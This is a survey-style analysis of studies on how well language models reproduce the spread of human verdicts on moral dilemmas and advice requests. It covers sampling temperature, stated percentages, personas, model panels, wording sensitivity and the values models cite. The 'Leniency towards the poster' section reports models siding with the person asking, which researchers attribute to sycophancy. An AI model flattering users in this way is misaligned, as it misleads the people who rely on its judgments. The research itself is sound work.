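Chance accounts for part of the gap between stated percentages and sampled answers. Thirty answers drawn from the true human distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. GPT-4's stated percentages have an error of 0.229. If these two errors combine like independent errors, 30 answers drawn at random from those percentages would have an error of about 0.26. Chance would then explain roughly half of GPT-4's gap, but only about a quarter of Claude Opus's.

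The results look different for base models, which have had only the first stage of training, on ordinary text. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers, including moral dilemmas. It used token probabilities for base models. For models trained to follow instructions, it used stated percentages, which a check had shown to be consistently better for those models. Instruction training improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree and worsened them where people are divided. Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects of the training, which makes models better at the task but narrows the range of their answers.

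Even with a suitable method, the best model in their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored only 40.8 on a scale where 0 is a uniform guess and 100 is a perfect prediction. Ten models scored below 0.

### Asking for a verdict again and again

Repeated sampling needs no access to probabilities and comes closest to what users see. Russo and colleagues use this method. They tried temperatures of 0 and 1 and chose 1 for their main results because it matched people better.

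Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how much such answers vary. They tested four models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, on 2,939 forum posts. For a random 200 of the posts, they asked each model for a verdict 15 times and calculated the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 if every answer is the same to 1 if all five verdicts are equally common:

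normalised entropy = −(1/ln 5) Σ_j p_j ln p_j.

| Model | Average normalised entropy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.043 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.157 |

When one of a model's 15 answers to a post differs from the rest, the normalised entropy is 0.15. Even DeepSeek V3, the most variable model, averaged only about that much. GPT-4.1 usually gave the same answer all 15 times. By comparison, the five-to-three vote on the airport story has a normalised entropy of 0.41.

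The temperature of 0.4 reduced the variation. A model that gave two verdicts probabilities of 90 and 10 percent at temperature 1 would give the less likely one only about once in 240 answers at 0.4. The figures are therefore lower than they would have been in Russo and colleagues' set-up. Researchers should report the temperature with any sampled split.

A more basic problem with reading these figures as predictions of the human vote is that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked who was at fault, not how many people would say so. A model that would put the sister's support at exactly 62.5 percent could still sensibly answer NTA all 15 times when asked who was in the wrong. Most people would also repeat their own verdict if asked 15 times, even if they knew that their friends were divided. Nearly identical answers to a request for a verdict are therefore not evidence that a model can't predict how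 people divide.

Repeated sampling is still the right method for some questions, such as how much disagreement an assistant's users will encounter. If thousands of people ask an assistant about similar family quarrels and it always takes the same side, they will encounter less disagreement than they would on the forum, even if the model could have described that disagreement accurately.

### How the wording of the question changes the answer

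A model that always gives the same answer to one prompt may give a different answer to a slightly different prompt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rewrite the posts in 11 ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites, and both judged that all 100 preserved the central conflict. The researchers also used a smaller sample to test changes to the instructions, without changing the posts.

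| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three identical runs that did not all agree) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| A line that defends or criticises someone in the story | 10.8% |
| The narrative viewpoint | 24.3% |
| The model explains before giving a verdict, not after | 22.8% |
| The instructions move to the system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions and no list of verdicts | 55.0% |

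Trivial edits changed no more verdicts than asking again did. But retelling the same events in the third person changed 27.3 percent of verdicts, and a first-person version without the forum's jargon changed 21.3 percent. Verdicts also differed in 28 percent of cases between prompts that asked for the explanation first and prompts that put the instructions in the system message, a block of instructions that developers place before the conversation.

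In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea because caffeine often made her anxious. Three of the four models initially said nobody was at fault. When the post ended with him saying he had done nothing wrong, instead of asking whether he had, three of the four switched to blaming him. Across all posts, lines in which posters defended themselves raised the share of verdicts against them by 1.9 percentage points.

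Verdicts that blamed nobody or everybody were the least stable. Changes to the story overturned 54.0 percent of "no one at fault" verdicts and 50.6 percent of "all at fault" verdicts, but only 8.9 percent of those that blamed the other party alone. Changing the instructions would probably overturn fewer verdicts on ordinary posts than it did in the test, which used 100 posts chosen to contain equal numbers of GPT-4.1's four main verdicts. In the full dataset, 55.6 percent of the models' verdicts blamed only the other party, which was the most stable verdict.

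Removing the list of verdicts had the largest effect, partly because the models often stopped judging. They gave no clear verdict in 21 percent of cases, and the share that blamed the poster alone fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent. Some of the difference may also come from how the free-form advice was sorted into verdicts. Another model did the sorting, and two people who sorted a sample of 100 replies agreed on the verdict only 66 percent of the time.

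Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, shows that newer models' verdicts still depend on the form of the answer. Huang put 20 established moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 1.35 million trials, and reversed the question ("approve" or "oppose"), the order of the options and the labels to measure separately how strongly each influenced the answer. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible influence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning leaned 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed almost no preference for either word, but leaned 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict even when neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no".

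A researcher who gave such a model one fixed prompt could easily take its preference for a word or position as a moral view. Researchers can correct for this by reversing the labels and options across prompts and averaging the results. Huang also let the models answer in free text and had a separate model record their decisions. These decisions agreed well with numerical ratings of the same dilemmas, with a median correlation of 0.87. Huang's prompt asked for a decision, unlike van Nuenen and Sachdeva's version without instructions. Free text can therefore collect verdicts reliably if the prompt asks for one.

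Text irrelevant to the case can change a small model's verdict probabilities. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports the average verdict probabilities of four models on forum posts with and without such text. Irrelevant text with a negative tone cut the probability that Qwen3-4B gave to YTA from 48.5 to 12.4 percent, and neutral text cut it to 22.1 percent. GPT-4.1's probability for YTA stayed between 5 and 7 percent.

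Because of this instability, pooling a model's answers to many versions of a prompt would yield more varied verdicts. But their spread would measure the model's sensitivity to wording, which may not match the disagreement among people who all read the same post.

### Asking for the percentages

The most direct method is to ask the model what share of people would give each verdict. This takes one query, and the answer doesn't depend on the model's ability to vary its own verdicts. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses this method based on Meister and colleagues' comparison.

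Ni and colleagues found an even clearer advantage for stated percentages on items where people were strongly divided. Stated percentages came closer to the human split on these items than repeated sampling did in 98.3 percent of their matched settings. However, their prompt put sampling at a disadvantage by asking for the most likely human label, because a perfect predictor would give the same label every time. The comparison shows that this prompt is a poor way to obtain a split, but a prompt that asked for the label of one randomly chosen person might have done better.

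People aren't especially good at the task either. When Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to estimate how various American groups had answered surveys, the workers' average error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages on the same surveys. Meister and colleagues don't find GPT-4's lower error reassuring, because people are known to misjudge their political opponents and nobody would replace a survey with people's guesses.

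Examples can improve a stated split, depending on what they contain. Meister and colleagues showed models the five most similar survey questions with the target group's percentages, which helped every model except GPT-3.5. Ni and colleagues also gave five examples, but people had agreed on four of them. These examples made predictions worse more often than better, although they helped with hate speech. Examples for a moral benchmark should probably cover the full range of disagreement and give the actual vote shares.

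A stated split describes what the model can report about people when asked, but Meister and colleagues point out that most simulations of people need individual answers. Ordinary software could produce these by drawing verdicts at random from the stated percentages, which avoids the model's difficulty with sampling.

### Whether reasoning helps

Ni and colleagues tested whether a model predicts disagreement better if it first works through the arguments on each side. The tests covered hate speech, emotion and the helpfulness of chatbot replies, and used models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models. Chat models learn from human feedback to give replies that people prefer. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learn to write long chains of reasoning by solving mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check.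 The smaller reasoning models in the study learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

The reasoning models' percentages were closer to the human split in only 18 percent of the comparisons on strongly divided items, compared with 62 percent on a random sample of items. Making the models think longer did not significantly improve their results on the divided items.

Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. When Ni and colleagues asked the ordinary chat models to reason step by step, the models' percentages improved in 70 percent of comparisons on divided items and 72 percent on the random sample. The type of training may matter more. The researchers read 40 items on which the largest reasoning model and its chat counterpart gave different predictions. In 85 percent, the reasoning model concentrated on the written labeling rules and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while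 the chat model considered how people from different backgrounds might react. Training on problems with one correct answer could encourage that assumption, but 40 hand-picked items aren't enough to establish the cause.

Other results are consistent with these. In Hu and colleagues' tests, allowing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reason at length lowered its score slightly, from 40.8 to 39.5. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied the instructions for four reasoning models, 19.4 percent of verdicts changed, close to the 22 to 28 percent for ordinary models. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Huang tested newer models and found that reasoning changed their response biases without removing them, but did not ask them to predict how human verdicts would split.

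Small models trained on human labels often did better than the large ones. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on thousands of items to predict the share of people who would apply a label. On a random sample of hate speech items, one had an average error of 0.115, compared with 0.135 for the best large model, and was better at identifying which items divided people.

One of the small models' apparent successes is misleading. On divided items about the helpfulness of chatbot replies, one small model had an error of 0.094, about half that of the best large model. But every share in that set is within 17 points of an even split, so a model could do well by always predicting something near 50 percent. On the random sample for the same task, the correlation between the small model's predicted disagreement and the actual disagreement was 0.003, so it had apparently learned nothing about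 which replies people disagree on.

### Assigning personas

Models may give uniform verdicts because the prompt doesn't specify whose verdict to give. Russo and colleagues therefore assigned a persona to each query. They estimated the distribution of ages and genders from commenters who had stated theirs, drew one combination at random each time, and told the model to answer as a forum member with those characteristics. In a second version, they used age, gender and political leaning inferred from commenters' activity elsewhere on Reddit, and gave these to the model as scores from −1 to +1 with an explanation of what the scores meant.

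Personas can produce a realistic split only if the model also reproduces the disagreement within each group. Suppose half the forum's commenters are women, and 70 percent of the women and 55 percent of the men would side with the sister in the airport story. Overall, 62.5 percent would side with her. A model that gives each persona its group's most common verdict would produce a 100 to 0 split in her favor, even if its estimates for both groups were exact. More detailed personas would help only to the extent that the added details predict people's verdicts.

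Models can also exaggerate the differences between groups. When Meister and colleagues asked models to answer as Democrats, the models gave a 25 percent chance of being "very likely" to read a given book, but only 12 percent of Democratic respondents chose that answer. The models gave "very unlikely" a 13 percent chance, but 33 percent of respondents chose it. Showing the models real percentages from similar questions greatly reduced this stereotyping. A persona prompt can therefore make a model's answers more varied but less accurate.

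### Pooling a panel of models

A panel gets its verdict distribution from the differences between several models rather than from the variation within one. Russo and colleagues used ten models from six families, including GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama. Each model gave a verdict on each dilemma. If there were more human judgments than models, the researchers drew more models at random from the same ten until the numbers matched. The panel came closer to the human splits than any single model.

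If each model always gives the same verdict on a case, a panel of ten models provides only ten opinions. Repeating the queries makes the count more precise but adds no new opinions. The models may also share training data and methods, so the panel could be equivalent to far fewer than ten independent judges.

The result also depends heavily on which models are on the panel. Sachdeva and van Nuenen recorded the verdicts of three models on 1,000 contested posts before the models saw one another's answers. The verdict was NTA in 79 to 85 percent of cases for GPT-4.1, about 55 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 51 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A panel of these three would average about 63 percent NTA. Replacing Gemini with a second copy of GPT-4.1 would raise the average to about 73 percent on the same posts.

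Researchers who use a panel should also collect each model's verdict separately. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen had pairs of models exchange verdicts and explanations simultaneously, Claude changed its initial verdict on 28 to 34 percent of posts and Gemini on 33 to 41 percent, but GPT-4.1 did so on at most 3 percent. Verdicts collected after deliberation would therefore understate the models' initial disagreement and shift towards those of the model that changed its verdict least often.

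## How closely models match the human split

Russo and colleagues tested ten models on the Moral Dilemma Dataset. The share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by an average of about 0.25 for OpenAI's models and 0.22 for a panel of all ten. On the dilemmas that divided people most evenly, the average difference rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.3 for the panel.

An error of 0.25 is large. If 60 percent of commenters find an action acceptable, a model with that error would predict 35 or 85 percent. A predictor that always answered 50:50 would also have an error of about 0.25 on this dataset.

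### Temperature, personas and the panel

The table shows the average error of each model and method. All ten models date from early 2025 or before.

| Model or method | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of ten models | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Personas inferred from Reddit activity | 0.33 | 0.27 |
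| Personas with a stated age and gender | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Every model did better at temperature 1 than at temperature 0, by 0.03 to 0.12. This is unsurprising, since answers hardly vary at temperature 0.

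OpenAI's models with a plain prompt did better than models given either kind of persona. Whether personas made any difference is less clear, because Russo and colleagues don't specify which models they gave them to. The ten models average 0.29 at temperature 1 without personas. If all ten were given personas, stating an age and gender changed nothing, and the personas inferred from Reddit activity helped slightly. If only OpenAI's models were given them, both kinds made the predictions worse.

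The panel beat the average model by a wide margin, but some of that margin comes from averaging itself. If 60 percent of people find an action acceptable, and one model predicts 100 percent and another predicts 20 percent, both are off by 40 points, but their average is exactly right. Pooling gains nothing when models err in the same direction, but the pooled error can never exceed the average of the separate errors. Comparing the panel with its best member is more informative, and that gain is only 0.01. Russo and colleagues' paired tests found that the panel was significantly better than every alternative, so the gain is probably real, but it requires running ten models instead of one.

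### What two simple rules would score

Russo and colleagues don't compare their models with trivial predictors, but we can calculate those predictors' errors from the consensus scores. For a dilemma with two possible verdicts and a consensus score of c, a prediction of 50:50 is off by c − 0.5, and a prediction that everyone will agree with the majority is off by 1 − c. These two errors add up to 0.5, so on any set of such dilemmas, at least one of the two rules has an average error of 0.25 or less.

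The five consensus bands are almost equal in size, so both rules average 0.25 if the scores are spread evenly within each band. The third rule in the table below always predicts 75 percent of the votes for the side that the majority chose.

| Consensus band | Always 50:50 | Always unanimous for the majority | Always 75:25 for the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
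| 0.7–0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The second and third rules are harder to apply than they look, because a predictor has to know which side won every vote. The first rule, answering 50:50 every time, requires no knowledge. GPT-4o mini matches its average error, and o1, o3-mini and the panel do slightly better. The other seven models have a higher average error than this rule.

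The exact figure of 0.25 depends on the bands having the widths that Russo and colleagues report. If the bands are instead fifths of a ranked list, one rule might average 0.20 and the other 0.30. The two averages would still add up to 0.5, so the better rule would be at least as hard to beat as one that averages 0.25.

The averages don't show how much the first two rules differ. Always answering 50:50 is nearly perfect on the most divisive dilemmas and very inaccurate on the clearest ones, and the reverse is true of always predicting unanimity. A model with an average of 0.25 could resemble either rule, so the results for each band are needed to tell which.

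OpenAI's models resemble the unanimity rule. Their error was about 0.34 in the most divided band, compared with 0.45 for the rule, so they hedged somewhat on divisive dilemmas. Given their overall average of 0.25, they must have averaged about 0.23 in the other four bands, slightly worse than the rule's 0.20. An error of 0.34 on a nearly even split corresponds to giving the same verdict about 84 percent of the time, if the model behaves the same way on every dilemma in the band.

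The match gets worse as people disagree more, as Russo and colleagues emphasise. Any predictor that strongly favours the majority view will show the same pattern, regardless of how much information it has about the disagreement. The noise floor, which is highest for evenly divided votes, also accounts for a small part of the decline.

### Two sources of error

A model's split can be wrong because its answers vary too little or because they favor the wrong side. The results at temperature 0 help separate these two causes. If a model gives the same verdict every time it is asked about a dilemma, its error is 1 − c when that is the majority verdict and c when it isn't, where c is the share of people who chose the majority verdict. A model that gave the majority verdict on every dilemma would have an average error of 0.25. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.34, and the extra 0.09 must come from dilemmas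 where it gave the minority verdict.

Each such mistake adds 2c − 1 to the error, which is 0.1 for a typical dilemma in the most divided band and 0.9 in the clearest. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the bands, GPT-4o mini would have sided with the minority on about 18 percent of dilemmas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an error of 0.41, on about 32 percent. GPT-4o mini must have contradicted some majorities of more than 70 percent, because picking the wrong side on every dilemma in the two most divided bands would have added only 0.08 to its error.

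The improvement at temperature 1 is limited evidence that models' answers track human disagreement, because a higher temperature could reduce error just by making answers more varied on every dilemma. The 75:25 rule halves the error of the unanimity rule in a similar way, by predicting the same split for every dilemma, including those on which nearly everyone agrees. The correlation of variances that Ni and colleagues use would show whether a model's answers vary more where people are more divided.

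### Even splits among independent readers

A larger test with newer models found even less variety. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) describe STAR, a benchmark built largely at Google Research from personality questionnaires. They reworded statements such as "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" as advice that an assistant might give, then had a model write short requests for advice in which one possible action follows the reworded statement and another goes against it. The requests test for empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, so many involve social judgment more than right and wrong.

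The researchers kept only the 2,262 requests that three reviewers had all approved. For each request, ten people from a pool of 550, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, chose the better action. Unlike the forum's commenters, they had no thread of replies to read. The researchers gave each request to each of 25 models 20 times at temperature 1, and the models answered in free text. Another model recorded which action each answer recommended, and a manual check of 100 of these records found no mistakes.

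When people were evenly divided on a request, the average model gave the same recommendation more than 91 percent of the time, or at least 18 times out of 20. If it had chosen each action with equal probability, its more common answer would have appeared about 59 percent of the time on average. Many individual models differed from the human split on these requests by nearly 50 percentage points, the largest error possible.

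Different models also tended to agree with one another. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten large models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Even on the requests that divided people evenly, an average of more than 83 percent of the models gave the same answer, compared with about 62 percent expected from ten coin tosses. The result was similar when the researchers used only one model from each developer, so it doesn't depend on similarities between models from the same developer.

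Ten votes are too few to show that opinion is evenly divided, since a five-to-five vote is compatible with a true share anywhere from 24 to 76 percent. Some of these requests probably had a modest majority that the models detected. But even a 76 percent majority would not justify giving the same answer 91 percent of the time if the aim were to reproduce the split.

The prompt accounts for some of the uniformity. It required the models to recommend exactly one action in no more than two sentences. Taubenfeld and colleagues added this instruction because most models in early trials replied that either action was possible. People could say that the actions were about equally good, but they did so in only 7 percent of their ratings, and the main conclusions held when the researchers excluded those ratings. STAR therefore shows how models respond when a user insists on a clear recommendation,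 and they might present both sides to a user who doesn't.

### Older models and the forum's consensus

Agreement between models seems to have been much lower a few years ago. Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave 10,826 forum posts about everyday dilemmas, dated October 2022 to March 2023, to seven models, most of them three times each. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for systematic disagreement. Alpha was 0.85 between runs of GPT-4 and 0.89 between runs of Claude Haiku, but only 0.27 between the two models. Of the seven models, GPT-4 agreed most with the forum's official verdicts, at 0.34.

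Some of the disagreement came from models that were strongly biased toward particular labels. The official verdict was NTA (the poster is not at fault) for 76.4 percent of posts, and GPT-4 gave it for 75 percent. Llama 2 7B gave it for 1 percent and blamed the poster alone for 79 percent. Mistral 7B gave NAH (nobody is at fault) for 39 percent and ESH (both are at fault) for 36 percent. A panel that includes Llama 2 7B will nearly always contain a vote against the poster, whether or not people disagree about the post, so the resulting variety gives no information about human disagreement.

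Sachdeva and van Nuenen nevertheless found that the seven models together approximated the forum's consensus. They grouped posts by how many models answered NTA and calculated the average share of commenters who said the same. That share rose with the number of models answering NTA, most steeply when three to five agreed. The same held for YTA (the poster is at fault).

This trend is evidence that agreement among models carries information about agreement among people, but it doesn't show that the panel can predict the split on a particular post. For example, four of the seven models might answer NTA on each of two posts, while 95 percent of commenters do so on one and 25 percent on the other. The commenters' average is 60 percent, close to the panel's 57 percent, but the panel is off by about 35 points on each post. Russo and colleagues calculated the error on each dilemma separately, which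 is why their panel looks less accurate.

The researchers also compared each model's three runs with the commenters' votes. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 Bison, the average share of commenters who said NTA generally rose with the number of runs that gave NTA. These models' occasional changes of verdict were therefore not entirely random, since they tended to occur on posts where fewer commenters agreed with the model's verdict.

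We can't conclude from this study and STAR that models have converged since 2023, because one study offered five verdicts, the other offered two actions, and the older panel included several small models. In the debate study described earlier, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave NTA at very different rates on contested posts. How much the models in a panel differ depends on the task as well as on how old the models are.

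### Leniency towards the poster

More varied answers would not correct a consistent preference for one side. In *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2025) looked for such a preference in five models from 2025. They used 847 of the forum's top-rated posts, 454 of which had an official verdict against the poster. They removed contested cases, so the study tests only whether models can identify a fairly clear majority.

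The models agreed with the forum much more often when it excused the poster than when it blamed them. Leaving out ties, the majority of the five models disagreed with the forum on 36.0 percent of the posts where it blamed the poster, but on only 9.9 percent of the others. The gap varied between models. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with 50.9 percent of the verdicts against posters and 89.3 percent of those in their favor, while Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with 73.8 and 74.8 percent.

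This kind of mistake produces a large error on clear cases. If 90 percent of commenters blame the poster, a model that always excuses the poster has an error of 0.90, compared with 0.10 for one that always blames the poster.

The mix of posts in the sample may exaggerate the models' leniency. The verdict went against the poster in more than half of them, compared with 17 percent in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's larger collection. A model that excused the poster whenever it was unsure would usually be right on the forum, but it would make many mistakes in this sample, and nearly all of them would look lenient.

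The way a story is told also seems to affect how closely models match the human split, based on a test by Russo and colleagues. On the original posts, the models' verdicts were close to the human ones when more than 90 percent of commenters supported the poster, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.12, but the divergence rose to over 0.35 when more than 90 percent opposed the poster. After a model rewrote the posts to remove the forum's framing, the two figures were 0.12 and 0.14. Russo and colleagues attribute the original difference to sycophancy, a tendency to take the side of the person asking. The comparison supports this explanation, although the rewriting also changed the wording in other ways.

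Not every model is more lenient than the forum. Among the older models Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested, GPT-3.5 blamed the poster alone in 31 percent of cases, nearly twice as often as the forum did. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 Bison did so less often than the forum.

Li and colleagues also had DeepSeek R1 translate the posts into Chinese and asked the same models to judge the translations. On posts where the forum had blamed the poster, the rate at which DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 agreed fell by more than 20 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's rate changed little. So a model could appear to match the forum quite well in one language and poorly in another. The cause is unclear, because the translation may have softened some stories, and DeepSeek R1 was judging its own translations.

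Models can also oppose a clear majority on questions that aren't about excusing or blaming someone. In one STAR request, someone has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people advised waiting, but Grok 4 said to book it. On requests where at least 80 percent of people agreed, even some of the strongest models went against the human preference 15 to 20 percent of the time, and small models often did little better than chance.

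### Similar results outside morality

The same lack of variety appears in tasks that have little to do with morality. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences from ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people have judged how the sentences in each pair are related. Kohli recorded when each model disagreed with the human majority and measured how strongly these errors were correlated between models. The average correlation on the main set was 0.39. By the formula for an effective number of votes used earlier for forum threads, nine such models are worth only

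9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes.

With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes, while ten human votes per item from the same data were worth between 4 and 6. Rewording the prompt and raising the temperature to 0.5 made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. Choosing models from different companies didn't prevent correlated errors either, since the three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different developers.

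Kohli also measured the total variation distance between the panel's votes and the full human split. It was 0.19 on the third of items with the least disagreement, 0.26 on the middle third and 0.35 on the third with the most. These figures somewhat overstate the panel's error because it had only nine votes. Nine randomly chosen people would differ from the full split by roughly 0.18 on items that divide people widely among three labels, but the panel's distance on the most disputed items was nearly twice that.

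We can't assume the figure of 2.2 votes holds for moral dilemmas, because nobody has measured it there with as many human judgments per item. But correlated errors would explain why the panel of ten in the Moral Dilemma Dataset barely improved on its best member.

Models released in 2026 still produce too little variety in simulations of human behavior. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) tested 20 models on tasks including economic games and personality surveys, and examined variety in seven leading ones. The six general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reproduced only 53 to 70 percent of the standard deviation of the human answers. The seventh, Centaur-70B, was trained on data from psychology experiments and reproduced 93 percent. It ranked second of the 20 models at matching the distribution of human answers, but 18th at predicting what particular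 people would do.

Part of this shortfall may come from the task. In most of the tests, the model had to predict one particular person's answer. If people of a certain age score from 20 to 40 on a personality scale, with an average of 30, the safest guess for each of them is 30. A model that knew the human distribution perfectly could therefore guess 30 for everyone, and its answers would show no variety.

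### What models know about the split

The same reasoning applies to the moral studies, in which models gave their own verdicts or recommendations. Those answers varied less than people's, but models might still be able to predict how people would divide.

Agreement between models also doesn't show that they would misjudge how divided people are. Taubenfeld and colleagues rightly point out that a preference for consistent answers can explain why one model repeats its answer, but not why ten models choose the same action. The models may have learned a similar view of good advice from similar training. Their recommendations would then agree even if each model could accurately predict that half of all people would disagree.

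Hu and colleagues provide more direct evidence with SimBench, since they asked conversational models for the percentages. They also built a trivial predictor into the score. For a single question, the score is

S = 100 × (1 − model's total variation distance / distance of a uniform guess).

In practice, the denominator is the average distance of a uniform guess over the whole dataset, because a per-question denominator would be zero for an evenly split question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest at 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 at 34.6 and DeepSeek-R1 at 34.5.

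If we convert the Moral Dilemma Dataset results to the same scale, using 0.25 as the error of a uniform guess, the panel scores 12, o1 scores 8, GPT-4o mini scores 0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores −16 and DBRX scores −36. The better scores on SimBench could mean that models predict people more accurately when asked to. But most of SimBench's 20 datasets aren't about morality, and the two studies tested different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

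In SimBench, larger models predicted human answers better, and each doubling in size raised the score by roughly the same amount. But *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that larger and newer models are more one-sided in their own moral choices. Llama-2-7B-Chat often gave the rule-breaking action in a dilemma a probability between 25 and 75 percent, while Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.1 usually gave it a probability near 0 or 100 percent. If both trends hold for the same models, the variety of a model's own choices is a poor guide to how well it predicts human answers.

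There is also evidence that the models lack information about how people split. A score of 40.8 closes less than half of the gap between a uniform guess and a perfect prediction, even though the models only had to state percentages. Instruction training also made predictions worse on divisive questions, where knowledge of the split is most useful. Some of the mismatch on moral dilemmas may therefore remain no matter how researchers phrase the question.

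*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks the same model several questions about the same case. In each case, someone witnesses an act by another person, and both the severity of the act and the closeness of the two people vary. Separate questions ask what would be morally right, what people would do and what the model would decide. The answers are only "yes" or "no", so a single forecast of what people would do doesn't show whether the model expects a 55 percent majority or a 95 percent one.

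For the Moral Dilemma Dataset, researchers could ask each model many times for its own verdict and then, in a separate conversation, ask what percentage of commenters would find the action acceptable. Scoring both against the same votes would show how much of the error comes from the way the question is asked. Russo and colleagues cut the average error to 0.08 by giving models sampled profiles of human values, which shows that the models' answers can be made to vary, but those profiles were drawn from what people had written.

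A model's stated percentages would need an average error well below 0.25 to be very informative about how people divide. The 75:25 rule, which uses only which side has the majority, has an average error of 0.125. Even a perfect predictor would have an average error of about 0.055, because each dilemma has so few votes. If a model's error fell between those two figures, its percentages would probably contain some information about which dilemmas divide people, and by how much.

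## Whether models give the range of reasons that people give

A model can reproduce the forum's split in verdicts and still give different reasons from the people who voted. In Russo and colleagues' graduate school example, two commenters both think the poster should pay the brother's fees. One says that family comes first, and the other says that paying would set a good example for the poster's children. Their verdicts count the same, but if the poster had no children, only the first commenter's reason would still apply.

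Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found that models matched people's judgments but not the grounds for them. Five models and two groups of people read about a doctor who discovers a colleague billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models' average ratings of the doctor's moral character across the four situations correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with those of the first group of 125 people. But these people thought a doctor who reported the fraud was no more eager to help others than one who kept quiet, while every model rated the whistleblower as more helpful, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale. People also suspected the whistleblower of more hostility, but the models did not consistently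 do so.

### From 3,783 expressions to 60 values

The Moral Dilemma Dataset keeps the reasons that commenters gave, and Russo and colleagues also told each model to explain its verdicts. To compare the two sets of explanations, they adapted a program from *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) that names the values in a piece of text. The original was trained on 218,000 values, rights and duties that GPT-4 listed for 31,000 everyday situations. For a lie that protects a friend's feelings, for example, the program names honesty and the friend's well-being.

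The program found 3,783 different expressions in the explanations, many of them as specific as "emotional well-being of Michael". Russo and colleagues grouped expressions with similar meanings into 73 clusters. These overlapped heavily, with a silhouette score of 0.09, where 1 means complete separation. GPT-4o mini then named the clusters and moved misplaced expressions. Finally, five research assistants reorganised the clusters by hand, and four of them arrived at the same 60 values.

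This method could make people look more varied than they are. Sorensen and colleagues built their program to list the values that bear on a situation, not to identify the reasons someone wrote down. It also counts some values separately that are close in meaning, such as welfare and well-being, or autonomy, freedom, individualism and self-reliance. If models always use the same phrase for an idea and people use several, the program may count one value for the models and three or four for the people. The published list of the 60 values also seems incomplete, since it has only 59 entries and omits honesty, one of the most common values in both sets of explanations.

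### Ten values make up most of what models mention

The table shows the models' five most common values, as percentages of all the values mentioned.

| Value | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Each group's ten most common values | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Nine of the ten most common values are the same for models and people. Models therefore tend to give reasons that people also give, but they seldom give less common ones.

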